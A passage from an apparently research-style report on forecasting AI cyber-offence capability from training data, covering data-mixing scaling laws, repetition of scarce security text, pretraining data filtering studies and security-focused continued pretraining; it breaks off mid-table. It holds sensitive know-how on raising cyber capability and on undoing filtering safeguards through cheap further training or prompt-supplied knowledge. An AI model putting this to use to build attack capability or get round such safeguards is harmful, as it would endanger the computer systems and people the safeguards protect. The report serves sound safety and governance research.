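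They fitted both versions to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and predicted the losses of models with 3 billion. On GitHub code, the simple version was off by 1.17% and the joint version by 2.51%. The simple version's errors on other domains ranged from 0.31% for a collection of web text to 4.45% for Wikipedia. About 10 to 20 mixes were enough to fit the formula.

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, tried to derive a formula from theory instead of fitting a curve to experimental results. They assume that all domains share basic skills, such as grammar, and that each also has rarer skills of its own. A model can learn only a limited number of skills, so the domains compete for capacity, and a domain with a larger share of the training data gets more of it. Under these assumptions, a larger model learns more of the rare skills in every domain, even if the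 mix stays the same. If writing exploits is one of those rare skills, more compute and more security data would each make a model more likely to learn it.

The table gives the average errors in two comparisons, both on mixes not used for fitting. Shukor and colleagues compared losses on code in models with 200 million parameters, using a simplified, linear version of RegMix. Dai and Zheng averaged over 17 domains in the 64 models with 1 billion parameters.

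| Formula | Error on code, 200 million parameters | Average error over 17 domains, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 0.44% | 6.99% |
| RegMix | 1.35% | 6.48% |
| Shukor and colleagues, simple version | 0.19% | 2.21% |
| Dai and Zheng | not tested | 1.53% |

Each team's formula did best in that team's own comparison, so independent tests would be useful. The ranking also depends on how error is measured. In the second comparison, the absolute error of Ye's formula was 0.059, close to the 0.052 of Apple's, so its large percentage error probably comes from domains where the loss was very low.

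Another successor predicts benchmark scores from the mix. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) fitted their formula, CAMEL, to small models and used it to choose a mix for a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active for each token. That model scored 45.1% on HumanEval, the test of writing short programs, compared with 35.4% from a mix designed by hand. They also found that the best share of code and mathematics falls as models grow, which contradicts the assumption that one mix is best at every scale.

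Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Aioli* that existing methods set the constants in their mixing laws inaccurately, which made their results inconsistent. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes their finding as that no existing method consistently beats using the same amount of every domain. Dai and Zheng's formula did beat equal amounts in all four of their experiments, but four experiments by one team are too few to show that it would do so consistently.

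For cyber capability, the formulas' average error is a smaller problem than the size of the shares they were fitted on. In the Apple experiments every domain made up at least 10% of each mix used for fitting, and Ye and colleagues varied their three domains in steps of 12.5 percentage points. Security text would probably make up a much smaller part of an ordinary mix, and exploit material a smaller part still. Because the formulas are smooth, they predict that a small share will have a small effect, which may be wrong. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* that a model may learn a domain full of facts only once its share passes a critical threshold, and that below the threshold even longer training can fail. A formula fitted only on shares above such a threshold would not predict that failure.

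### What more code does to a model

Researchers have varied code more often than any other part of the data mix, and it is the part closest to hacking. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters on data with and without code. Compared with training on text alone, adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, world knowledge by up to 4.2%, and performance on code about twelvefold. These gains are relative, and the gain on code is so large mainly because a model that has seen almost no code can barely write it.

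*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, by Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, tests two ways of adding code to the training data. One set of experiments held the total amount of data constant, so more code meant less ordinary text. The other held the amount of ordinary text constant and added code. Comparing them shows whether a skill suffers because of the code itself or because the model trained on less text. Neither design separates the share of code from its amount, and the second also increases compute as code is added. More code helped with mathematics and with tasks that need structured output, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula. It could harm knowledge of the world and tasks that depend on grammar or the forms of words.

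Aryabumi and colleagues found that training data with about 25% code was best for reasoning in ordinary language. This is close to the 15–25% that Liu and colleagues estimated from 92 released models. However, Liu and colleagues checked their estimate by training models with just 460 million parameters, and they measured these models after only a tenth of the planned training, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

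Later work has given more mixed results. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares nine mixes with 25%, 35% or 45% code. In models with 1 billion parameters, more code correlated strongly with lower scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday physical situations (−0.94), but moderately with higher scores on Social IQA (0.51). The paper warns that such findings may not carry over to larger models. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) studies fine-tuning instead of pretraining. Across 14 base models, training on code alone or on an equal mix of code and text gave the best result on all code-writing tasks, 86% of tasks in mathematics and understanding code, and 64% of language tasks.

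*Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied only 30% of the training data and tested whether models got better at a task when they trained on more data for it. It found a detectable response for 14 of 27 tasks. The tasks that models learned most readily were not the ones that helped most with writing code. So it isn't safe to assume that material about a skill teaches that skill, at least in small models and with modest amounts of material.

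These experiments measured reasoning, general knowledge, language, mathematics or programming, but none measured offensive cyber capability. The closest skill they covered is writing code, where the benefit of training on more code is large and consistent. Some of that benefit probably carries over to offensive cyber capability, since attackers need to read and write code. But the size of the effect can't be estimated from a test like HumanEval, because writing a short program that sorts a list requires little of the reasoning about memory and defences that goes into an exploit.

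### Why a larger share means repetition

The worked example raised the share of security text from 1% to 5% as if the supply were unlimited. The Apple formula makes the same assumption, which Shukor and colleagues call unrealistic for scarce, high-quality sources. In practice, a developer who wants a larger share of a scarce kind of text has to repeat documents.

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, give the number of passes over the text as

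r = h · D_total / D_target

where h is the share of the scarce text, D_total is the number of training tokens and D_target is the number of unique tokens of that text. They count the value of repeated text as

effective tokens = D_target · (1 + r₁ · (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

The constant r₁ controls how quickly repetition loses its value. Early passes count almost in full, and after many passes the total levels off at (1 + r₁) times the unique text.

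Suppose a developer has 5 billion unique tokens of security text and trains on 15 trillion tokens in total. The 5 billion and r₁ = 15 are invented for illustration.

| Share of security text | Tokens used in training | Passes over the same text | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15 billion | 3 | 14 billion |
| 1% | 150 billion | 30 | 69 billion |
| 5% | 750 billion | 150 | 80 billion |

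Raising the share of security text from 0.1% to 1% increases the value of that text almost fivefold. Raising it from 1% to 5% adds only 16%, although the model trains on five times as many security tokens. A forecast based only on the share would therefore predict a large jump in capability where there might be almost none.

The last row is probably too generous. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) notes that formulas like this predict that the loss will level off, but in its experiments the loss began to rise after too many repeats. The model had started to memorise the documents instead of learning from them.

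Studies disagree on how many passes over the same data are too many. Earlier work, which repeated an entire dataset, found that about four passes were nearly as good as new data. In more than 2,000 training runs, Sedova and colleagues found that a scarce source could be repeated for 15 to 20 passes if the rest of the mix was fresh. Their scarce sources included text in languages such as German and Swahili, as well as mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Li and colleagues got the best results with around five passes for mathematics and fewer for code. Their scarce data often made up a large part of the mix, leaving less fresh text, which may explain some of the difference.

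The studies also differ on how model size affects how often developers should repeat scarce data. Sedova and colleagues found that they should repeat it less when training larger models. Li and colleagues found that they can repeat it slightly more if training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, as they usually do in practice.

Repetition also distorts the results of the small experiments that the forecasts depend on. A short test run might go through the scarce text once where the full run would go through it 16 times, so the text looks more useful in the test than it will be in the full run. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Repetition Mismatch*, using a model with 1.17 billion parameters and a small set of Wikipedia articles. When they took the best mix from a test run with a sixteenth of the tokens, the recommended share was wrong by 85 percentage points.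 When they also cut the scarce text to a sixteenth, so that the number of repeats matched the full run, the error fell to 10 points.

A developer can get around the shortage by defining the scarce material more broadly. When Sedova and colleagues ranked web pages by quality, training on a larger set from just below the top 1% gave a final loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for many repeats of the top 1% alone. By analogy, a developer who runs out of exploit material may gain more from general security writing than from another pass over the same exploits. The developer can also generate new text or new agent runs, to which the limits on repetition don't apply in the same form.

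### From loss to a finished attack

Predicting a model's loss on security text, even perfectly, is not enough to predict whether its attacks will succeed. CAMEL predicts benchmark scores from losses by applying an S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of them. Li, Gu and Zhang needed more than 200 sets of validation text to fit the curves accurately. The errors were low on all 14 benchmarks they tried, but these were benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval, in which a model answers one question or writes one short program.

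The method works only on tasks where small models have some success. They would mostly score zero on exploit development, so researchers could not tell from the results where scores would begin to rise.

Long attacks add another difficulty, because a small change in the success rate at each step can greatly change the success rate of the whole attack. Suppose a model must complete all 32 steps of an attack, the number in AISI's range The Last Ones. If each step is independent and succeeds with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p³². Raising p from 90% to 97% raises that probability from 3.4% to 38%, a factor of about 11.

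Small errors in a forecast grow in the same way. A forecast of 97% success per step, give or take 2 points, leaves a wide range for the whole attempt, from a 19% chance of success at 95% per step to 72% at 99%.

The calculation is only a rough guide because real steps are not independent. Some steps are much harder than others, and a model that misunderstands the network will fail at several in a row. Still, the calculation fits the one available result fairly well. Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, which implies a success rate of about 96% per step. At that rate, a model should complete about 18 steps on average before its first failure. The actual average was 22, but with only ten attempts the difference could be chance.

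The calculation also assumes that one failure ends the attack, but an agent can usually try again. If a model succeeds at 90% of steps and gets one independent second try at each, its success rate per step rises to 99% and its chance of finishing the attack from 3% to 72%. Noticing a failure and trying something else may therefore matter more than a slightly better grasp of security text. A mixing law that predicts only the loss on security text would miss an improvement in recovering from failures.

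### What these formulas could forecast

A developer could probably forecast the loss on security text quite well, but would need to treat it as a separate domain, train small models on a few dozen mixes, and repeat the data as many times as the planned run will. If the results resembled those for code, the error would be a few percent at most. None of the mixing laws described here treated security text as a separate domain.

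Multiple-choice scores also seem predictable. CAMEL predicted MMLU scores well, and WMDP-Cyber has the same four-option format. A forecast would help track what a model knows about attacks and give a regulator some reason to look more closely at one planned model than at another, even if both used the same compute.

These formulas are less promising for CTF tasks, and they could not give a reliable forecast for exploit development or a cyber range. Zero scores and long chains of steps are part of the problem. Another part is that the formulas describe pretraining with a fixed mix, while models learn much of their work as agents in post-training. Forecasts would also have to extrapolate far beyond the models on which researchers have tested the formulas. The largest language model in the Apple study was trained with 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute in the Llama 3 70B example, and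 today's frontier models are larger still.

Splitting security text into several domains might improve the predictions. These formulas treat every token in a domain alike, so they predict the same result for a mix with 1% security text whether that text is update notices or detailed accounts of working exploits. Separate domains would fix this, but each would have an even smaller share of the mix and less unique text, and the formulas are least reliable under those conditions.

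## Experiments that remove data before training

A developer can train two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, but first remove the security text from one model's data. If the filtered model is worse at attacking computers by more than chance would explain, the missing text must be the cause. Statistics across released models can't show this because those models differ in too many other ways.

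Developers could also use filtering, the removal of chosen documents or tokens before training, to make a model safer, and most of these studies were designed to test whether that works. Researchers have filtered out data on biology, medicine, weapons research and viral proteins. Only one published study seems to have removed cybersecurity material, and it didn't test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks.

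### The study that removed security papers

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted to build a model whose dangerous knowledge a developer could switch off. Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of extra neurons to the network for each sensitive subject and steers what the model learns about the subject into that group. Deleting the group removes much of the knowledge. For comparison, they also trained ordinary models from scratch on filtered data, and those are the models relevant to this section.

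The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and the following data.

| Kind of text | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 13.4 billion | 83.2% |
| Code, except Lisp | 2.4 billion | 14.9% |
| General scientific papers | 160 million | 1.0% |
| Lisp code | 40 million | 0.25% |
| Virology papers | 40 million | 0.25% |
| Nuclear physics papers and reports | 40 million | 0.25% |
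| Cybersecurity papers | 40 million | 0.25% |

Every model trained on the core data in the top three rows, about 16 billion tokens. The baseline also trained on all four small domains, with Lisp, a fairly rare programming language, standing in for specialised code. Each of the five filtered versions added at most one small domain to the core, so four of the five had no cybersecurity papers. Leaving those papers out reduces training compute (C = 6ND) by a quarter of one percent, which is too little for any compute threshold to detect.

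Without the general scientific papers, a filtered model might predict security papers badly just because its training data contained nothing laid out like a scientific paper. All the papers went through the same conversion, so any remaining gap should reflect their subject.

The experiment's weak point is its definition of cybersecurity. The 40 million tokens come from papers in the online repository arXiv, in the categories for security and cryptography, networking and operating systems. Much of that material has little to do with breaking into computers. To show which words a filtered model finds harder to predict, Roland and colleagues used a sentence that defines the success rate of attacks that trick an AI classifier into mislabelling its input. The model had the most trouble with words like "attack" and "misclassify", and hardly any with ordinary grammar. So the model did lack knowledge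 of the field, but that knowledge would be of little use for breaking into a server.

The experiment also labelled whole datasets instead of individual documents, so any security text among the web pages and code stayed in. Web pages and code are more likely than academic papers to contain working exploits. If only 0.3% of the core data concerned security, that would be 48 million tokens, more than the experiment removed.

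### Measuring a loss of skill in compute

The study's main measure is validation loss, which is hard to compare between domains because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into a compute ratio:

compute ratio = (training steps the baseline needs to reach the filtered model's loss) / (training steps the baseline needs to reach its own final loss)

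A ratio of 1 means the filtered model predicts the text as well as the finished baseline. A ratio of 0.5 means it predicts the text only as well as the baseline did halfway through training.

To calculate the ratio, they measure the baseline's loss on each domain about 100 times during training and fit a curve to the results:

L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants to fit. Solving for s gives the number of steps that corresponds to any loss:

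s = (A / L)^(1/α) − s₀

In an invented example, A = 8, s₀ = 0, α = 0.1, and the baseline trains for 20,000 steps. Its loss is 3.18 at 10,000 steps and 2.97 at the end. A filtered model with a final loss of 3.18 therefore has a compute ratio of 0.5, although its loss is only about 7% higher than the baseline's. The measure turns small differences in loss into large differences in compute, which is reasonable because even a small improvement late in training takes a lot of compute. However, a ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that the model has half the baseline's skill.

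A warm-up experiment with children's stories gives some idea of what a partial loss looks like. The researchers filtered out several topics, including aliens, and the filtered models averaged 0.78 on the missing topics. Given the start of a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his home, the unfiltered model continued with a spaceship landing in the backyard. A model trained on no alien stories could still continue the story, but only with things from the topics it had trained on, in this case a dancing broomstick and a little robot.

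### What the filtered models lost

The filtered models at 800 million parameters had an average compute ratio of 0.99 on the core data, so filtering barely reduced their general performance. Roland and colleagues plot cybersecurity separately in some graphs, but the numbers they give for removed knowledge are averages over several domains. In a test at 200 million parameters, a model whose main network had trained only on core data scored 0.61 on the removed domains.

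A model that never trained on these subjects still predicted text about them as well as the baseline did about 60% of the way through its training. It had learned most of what it needed from general text and ordinary code. If the same holds for cybersecurity alone, removing 40 million tokens of papers would leave a model that knows less about the subject but still knows a good deal.

Filtering also depends heavily on finding the relevant text. In another test, on a model with 400 million parameters, the researchers hid the labels of half the data, and the filter let all the unlabelled text through. The compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.85. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different model sizes, but missing half the material seems to have reduced the filter's effect by more than half. GRAM did better under the same conditions, with a ratio of 0.60. In *Beyond Data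 Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) likewise see a use for confining knowledge to removable parts of a model when labelling errors are unavoidable.

As expected, the model trained without security papers was worse at predicting them, and the study gives a rough idea of how much worse. It doesn't show whether the removal affects a model's ability to carry out attacks. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same research, states that the evaluations measure next-token prediction and not performance on real tasks. Evidence from tests closer to a real skill has to come from other fields.

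### Larger experiments in other fields

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, aiming to keep out knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology counterpart of WMDP-Cyber. They used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 relevant documents. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two of those terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in a final part that used more specialised text. A weaker version passed the flagged documents in the final part to a small classifier, which cleared almost half of them.

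Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered training data repeated a few documents to replace the removed ones, so every model, filtered or not, trained on 550 billion tokens and used about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND rule. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%. Filtering suppressed the knowledge this benchmark tests about as well as the best safeguards that developers add after training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no harm to unrelated abilities.

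Anthropic got a smaller effect when it removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point margin above chance. Scores for code, prose and general knowledge didn't drop significantly.

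In the same study, the researchers tested several classifiers on artificial documents. The most accurate was a large model with written instructions about what to flag. But when they added it as a second check on real data, the trained model's performance on the weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A developer's statement that it filtered its data with an accurate classifier is therefore weak evidence about the finished model.

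The largest effect comes from an experiment on medical text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents about medicine with removing only the medical words and phrases. At the largest size, the model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The model with document filtering did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

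The 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the curve below the smallest model. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size when developers scale parameters and tokens together, as Rathi and Radford did, so their largest model used only about 870 times as much compute as their smallest. But the effect also appeared in ordinary tests. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering cut the correctness of free-form answers to health questions at least tenfold. Performance fell slightly in biology and hardly at all in other subjects.

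A factor of 30 corresponds to a compute ratio of about 0.03, far below the 0.61 in the study with security papers. Part of the difference arises because the medical study compares a filtered model with smaller, fully trained models rather than with an earlier stage of the same model. It probably matters more that the medical filter was more thorough. It searched the whole dataset and removed medical text wherever it found it, while Roland and colleagues removed only a few separate collections. A filter that removed security text from web pages and code might have a much larger effect than 0.61 suggests.

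### How much of the data mattered

In all these studies, removing text changed the model even though training compute stayed the same or nearly the same. This supports the idea that the data mix provides information about a model that compute doesn't. But it doesn't mean a forecaster could predict the size of the effect from how much text was removed.

The best evidence on this comes from models that process proteins instead of language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the data. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data. At 650 million parameters, the narrow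 filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 and the wide one raised it by 0.161, so removing 42 times as much data had only 1.6 times the effect.

One family of viruses, the retroviruses, accounted for more than three quarters of the drop in performance at the largest size. The unfiltered model was best at predicting proteins from this family, so its performance there had the furthest to fall. If security text behaves similarly, its total share of the training data may be a poor predictor of cyber capability, and a few especially useful kinds of material could matter much more. Nobody has established which kinds those would be.

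Further training can also undo the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues and Rathi and Radford both found that restoring filtered knowledge takes much more further training than undoing a safeguard added after training. But Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of even their largest protein model for under $80, using less than half a percent of the compute that went into training it. Scale AI reports that removed knowledge may persist inside filtered biology models. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) also disputes that filtering itself explains how well the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted further training. A forecast based on a description of the pretraining data therefore applies to a model only until someone trains it further.

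### Does filtering get stronger in larger models?

Frontier models are far larger than any in these experiments, so a forecaster needs to know whether the effect of filtering grows or shrinks with model size.

Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The core data grew from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and the four small domains together always came to 1% of it. At each size, they trained one filtered model on only the core data and virology, leaving out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. The average compute ratio on those three domains fell as the models grew, meaning the larger filtered models were further behind their baselines.

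Their suggested explanation is that a small model is still learning how language works in general, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned this, so more of its further progress on a subject depends on text about that subject, which filtering removes. The trend is encouraging for filtering, but the results at 2 and 5 billion parameters come from a single run of each model.

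A compute ratio is also measured against a baseline that improves with size. Roland and colleagues point out that their bigger models were still better at the removed subjects, in absolute terms, than their smaller ones. A regulator worried about what a model can do should care about the absolute level. A large filtered model could lag far behind an unfiltered model of the same size and still be more dangerous than a small model trained on all the security text.

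The medical study by Rathi and Radford found the same trend for both kinds of filter. Maiwald and colleagues found it in proteins, using a test closer to a real skill. They had models predict how mutations change the way a protein works, and scored the predictions by their correlation with laboratory results. For viral proteins, going from the smallest to the largest model raised the correlation by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it, about a third as much. For other proteins, the gain was almost the same without filtering (0.232) and with it (0.231).

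*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) complicates this. It mainly tests a way to suppress medical knowledge during training, but Glarou and Jaggi also trained models with filtering alone and measured how much filtering raised the loss on the correct answers to medical questions.

| Parameters | Rise in loss, document filtering | Rise in loss, token filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 |
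| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 |

The effect of token filtering grew with model size, although a stricter filter at the largest size may explain part of the last increase. The effect of document filtering stayed about the same across sizes, and the amount of further training needed to undo it didn't grow.

These results may disagree with the others less than they seem to, because a constant gap in loss becomes a growing gap when converted to compute. If filtering always raised the loss by 0.2 on the curve from the earlier example (α = 0.1), the compute ratio would be (3.0/3.2)¹⁰ = 0.52 for a baseline with a loss of 3.0, and (2.0/2.2)¹⁰ = 0.39 for a larger baseline with a loss of 2.0. The filter would appear stronger at the larger scale even though it added the same amount to the loss. This can't explain the protein results, where the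 gap in loss itself widened, but it may partly explain why document filtering of language models appears to get stronger with scale.

The largest model in the scaling runs was trained with about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a two-thousandth of the compute in the Llama 3 70B example. For cyber capability, removing security text might matter less as models grow, because larger models reason better and may be able to work out how to attack a program from their general knowledge of code. Whether that happens depends on how separate security knowledge is from programming knowledge.

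### Can a filter separate hacking from programming?

Since 2023, some people have argued for excluding security text from training. They say such text is easy to recognise because records of known vulnerabilities, descriptions of attack techniques and manuals for security tools use a distinctive vocabulary. In their view, most users don't need this knowledge, and the few who do could train a specialised model. The material is also narrow, so removing it should do little harm to a model's other abilities. A filter could miss some documents and still work, since language models need many examples to learn anything well. A model without this knowledge would have to look it up or rediscover decades of attack techniques by itself, which might at least delay it.

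The filtering studies support parts of this argument. Filtering with a simple list of key terms worked for biology, took little compute, and did no visible harm to other skills. At least some researchers had expected biology to be hard to separate too, so pessimism about cybersecurity could also be wrong.

But recognising the text is probably harder than the argument assumes. Rathi and Radford give the example of "virus", which may belong to medicine or computer security depending on the words around it. Many security terms are similarly ambiguous, because programmers also use words like "injection", "overflow" and "privileges" in ordinary code. Security knowledge also comes in fragments, such as a two-line fix in a large project, and a model can learn from them. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. A document filter would have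 to discard a whole file to remove the fix, while a token filter could remove just the two lines, if it recognised them.

Text can improve a skill without mentioning it, as Rathi and Radford note, and a classifier that looks for a subject will miss such text. For hacking, likely examples are low-level code and technical writing about how memory works. A filter for security text would leave these in, and a developer who wants a model that programs well would want to keep them.

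Cybersecurity may differ most from biology in how much a model can work out without having seen similar data. One of the questions in WMDP-Bio asks which mutations scientists observed when a strain of bird flu spread through the air between mammals. The answer is a laboratory result, and a model that never saw it would have great difficulty working it out. A weakness in a program, by contrast, is in the code itself, and a model that reads the code carefully enough may find it without having read about anything similar. The model can also run the program, see what happens and try again. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a virus family to become good at predicting that family, and didn't readily generalise from others. Models probably need such closely related data much less for software, but no experiment has compared the two fields.

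The claim that removing security text does little harm elsewhere is also untested. Anthropic's weapons filter left coding skill intact, but programming requires almost no knowledge of weapons such as nerve agents. The medical experiments offer a better comparison, because biology is about as close to medicine as programming is to hacking. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents, the loss on biology questions rose by 0.30 to 0.49, roughly a quarter to a third of the rise for medicine, while general knowledge hardly changed. Their filter was broad, removing a fifth of all tokens. A similar decline in programming skill would do serious commercial harm, and few developers would accept it.

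A related worry is that a model without security knowledge would write insecure code. Supporters of filtering reply that writing safe code and attacking it require different knowledge. A programmer has to know the common mistakes but not how to turn one into a working exploit, and compilers and operating systems add many defences automatically. A filter could therefore, in principle, keep advice on safe coding and drop exploit material, but a single document often contains both, because the clearest way to explain a mistake is to show what an attacker could do with it.

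This suggests that filtering would affect some cyber tests much more than others. It should lower scores on WMDP-Cyber, which tests the same kind of knowledge as the biology and weapons tests. Scores on CTF tasks might fall somewhat, since familiarity with standard tricks helps on many of them. Exploit development and cyber ranges depend more on careful reasoning and following a long plan, so the effect could be small, at least for strong models. These predictions are guesses based on what each test requires.

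An experiment on the scale of *Deep Ignorance* could check much of this. Researchers would train two models on the same ordinary code and the same number of tokens, but remove security text from every source in one model's data. Both models would then take a multiple-choice test, a programming test and a set of very easy CTF tasks.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Even a perfect filter controls only what a model learns in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous biological information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance in results from a search tool. Some safeguards added after training helped prevent this, but none of the defences they tried stopped someone who both supplied such information in the prompt and trained the model further.

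This is a large gap for cyber capability, because agents routinely search the web and read documentation while they work. Several of the main tests also supply such knowledge. CyberGym gives the model a description of the bug, ExploitBench gives it the patch, and ExploitGym gives it an input that already triggers the flaw. Even if filtering had removed everything about a particular vulnerability from the training data, the model would get much of the missing information from the task.

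In a forum discussion of their study, Roland and colleagues argue that filtering is still worthwhile. The developer of a closed model can monitor users' prompts and step in before the model gives a dangerous answer, and a model that has to read about a subject first needs more compute to answer. Monitoring doesn't work once anyone can download the model. The need for extra compute applies to every model, but it also makes filtering look more effective in a test than it would be in practice. If a filtered model needs more tokens to catch up, a test with a small token budget will end before it does so, while a patient attacker can pay for more tokens.

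## Experiments that add security text

Filtering experiments require training models from scratch, which is expensive. Adding text costs much less because a developer can start from an existing model. In continued pretraining, the developer trains a finished model further on text from one field, still by predicting the next token, and compares the result with the original.

Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B by training Llama 3.1 8B on another 5.1 billion tokens of security text. Meta had already trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND rule (compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens), the added text raised training compute by only 0.03%. Any real improvement must therefore come from the kind of text, not the extra compute.

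### Three models and their data

The security company Trend Micro built Primus from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMUS*, first assembled 191 million tokens from selected sources by crawling websites, downloading official datasets and adding threat intelligence that the company's experts had collected by hand. About half of the tokens came from descriptions of known vulnerabilities and a third from security companies' websites. The rest included news, books, Wikipedia articles and reports on malware.

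To find more, the researchers trained a small classifier to tell this text from random web pages and ran it over FineWeb, a public collection of about 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text. The classifier scored each page from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o checked 50 pages from each range of scores. Fewer than half of the checked pages scoring below 0.003 were about security, so the researchers discarded all pages below that score. Removing near-duplicates then reduced the remaining 15.3 billion tokens to 2.57 billion.

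Cisco built its security model from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no instruction training. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes a crawler that began at security websites and followed links from relevant pages. Filtering with a list of about 800 security terms let through too many irrelevant documents, so the team trained a classifier on 26,000 documents labelled by a Gemini model. The classifier scored 0.924 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of flagged documents that are relevant with the share of relevant documents that are flagged. The pipeline reduced 4 tebibytes of raw data to 5.1 billion tokens.

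Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026), from Khalifa University and two European universities, built RedSage from Qwen3 8B Base. To find security text, they trained a classifier on 4.6 million labelled texts from Reddit, StackExchange and arXiv. The classifier selected 89.8 billion tokens from FineWeb. They mixed in some general educational text so that the model would not forget other subjects, removed duplicates, and kept the most recent quarter of the text to save compute, which left 11.7 billion tokens. They also gathered 850 million tokens of curated text, including hacking tutorials, tool manuals, internet standards and vulnerability records.

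### How much of the web is about security

These filters give a rough estimate of how much security text an ordinary model trains on. Primus kept 0.1% of FineWeb and RedSage kept 0.52%. Much of the difference probably comes from where each team set its cut-off. With the Primus classifier, a cut-off of 0.9 would have kept 1.2 billion tokens and a cut-off of 0.001 would have kept 35 billion.

The RedSage figure may also include many false alarms. About one in six documents in the team's validation set concerned security, and the published results imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the others. It flagged only 0.5% of all web documents, so it must have had a lower false-alarm rate there, but false alarms could still account for much of the total. The figure may also miss some security text. Kassianik and colleagues found that FineWeb's language filter would discard useful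 vulnerability descriptions because they don't look enough like English, and FineWeb leaves out most code repositories.

Probably 0.1% to 0.5% of web text concerns security. In 15 trillion tokens of web text, that would be 15 to 75 billion tokens, including duplicates. The unmodified Llama model had therefore probably already trained on several times as much security text as Cisco added. These experiments compare a model trained on some security text with one trained on more. Part of the added text is repetition, and a model learns less from each pass over the same text.

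The added text also came at the end of training, where it made up most or all of the data. This probably gave it more influence than the same tokens would have had if scattered through the whole run. A declared mix that listed only totals would show an increase of 0.03%, but not when the text was added or how concentrated it was.

### What improved

Yu and colleagues trained separate models on the curated text, the web text and both. The table gives scores in percent, except in the last row, where the model estimates a vulnerability's severity on a scale from 0 to 10.

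| Test | Original Llama | Curated text | Web text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISSP (a professional exam) | 70.7 | 71.3 | 71.9 | 72.3 |
| CTI-Bench, questions on threats | 64.2 | 66.1 | 66.0 | 66.8 |
| CTI-Bench, naming the type of weakness | 59.1 | 61.0 | 66.8 | 67.8 |
| CTI-Bench, identifying attack techniques | 27.2 | 28.3 | 30.1 | 31.4 |
| CyberMetric (general security questions) | 85.6 | 86.0 | 86.2 | 86.6 |
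| SecEval (general security questions) | 49.7 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 50.1 |
| CTI-Bench, average error in severity (lower is better) | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.15 | 1.09 |

The paper's headline improvement of 15.88% sounds larger than it is. Yu and colleagues calculated it by adding the first six scores as fractions and subtracting the severity error, which is on a different scale. Almost half of the improvement comes from the change in severity error. The average of the other six scores rose by 3.1 percentage points.

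RedSage has a similar breakdown by type of text, again in percent.

| Test | Original Qwen3 | Web text | Curated text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
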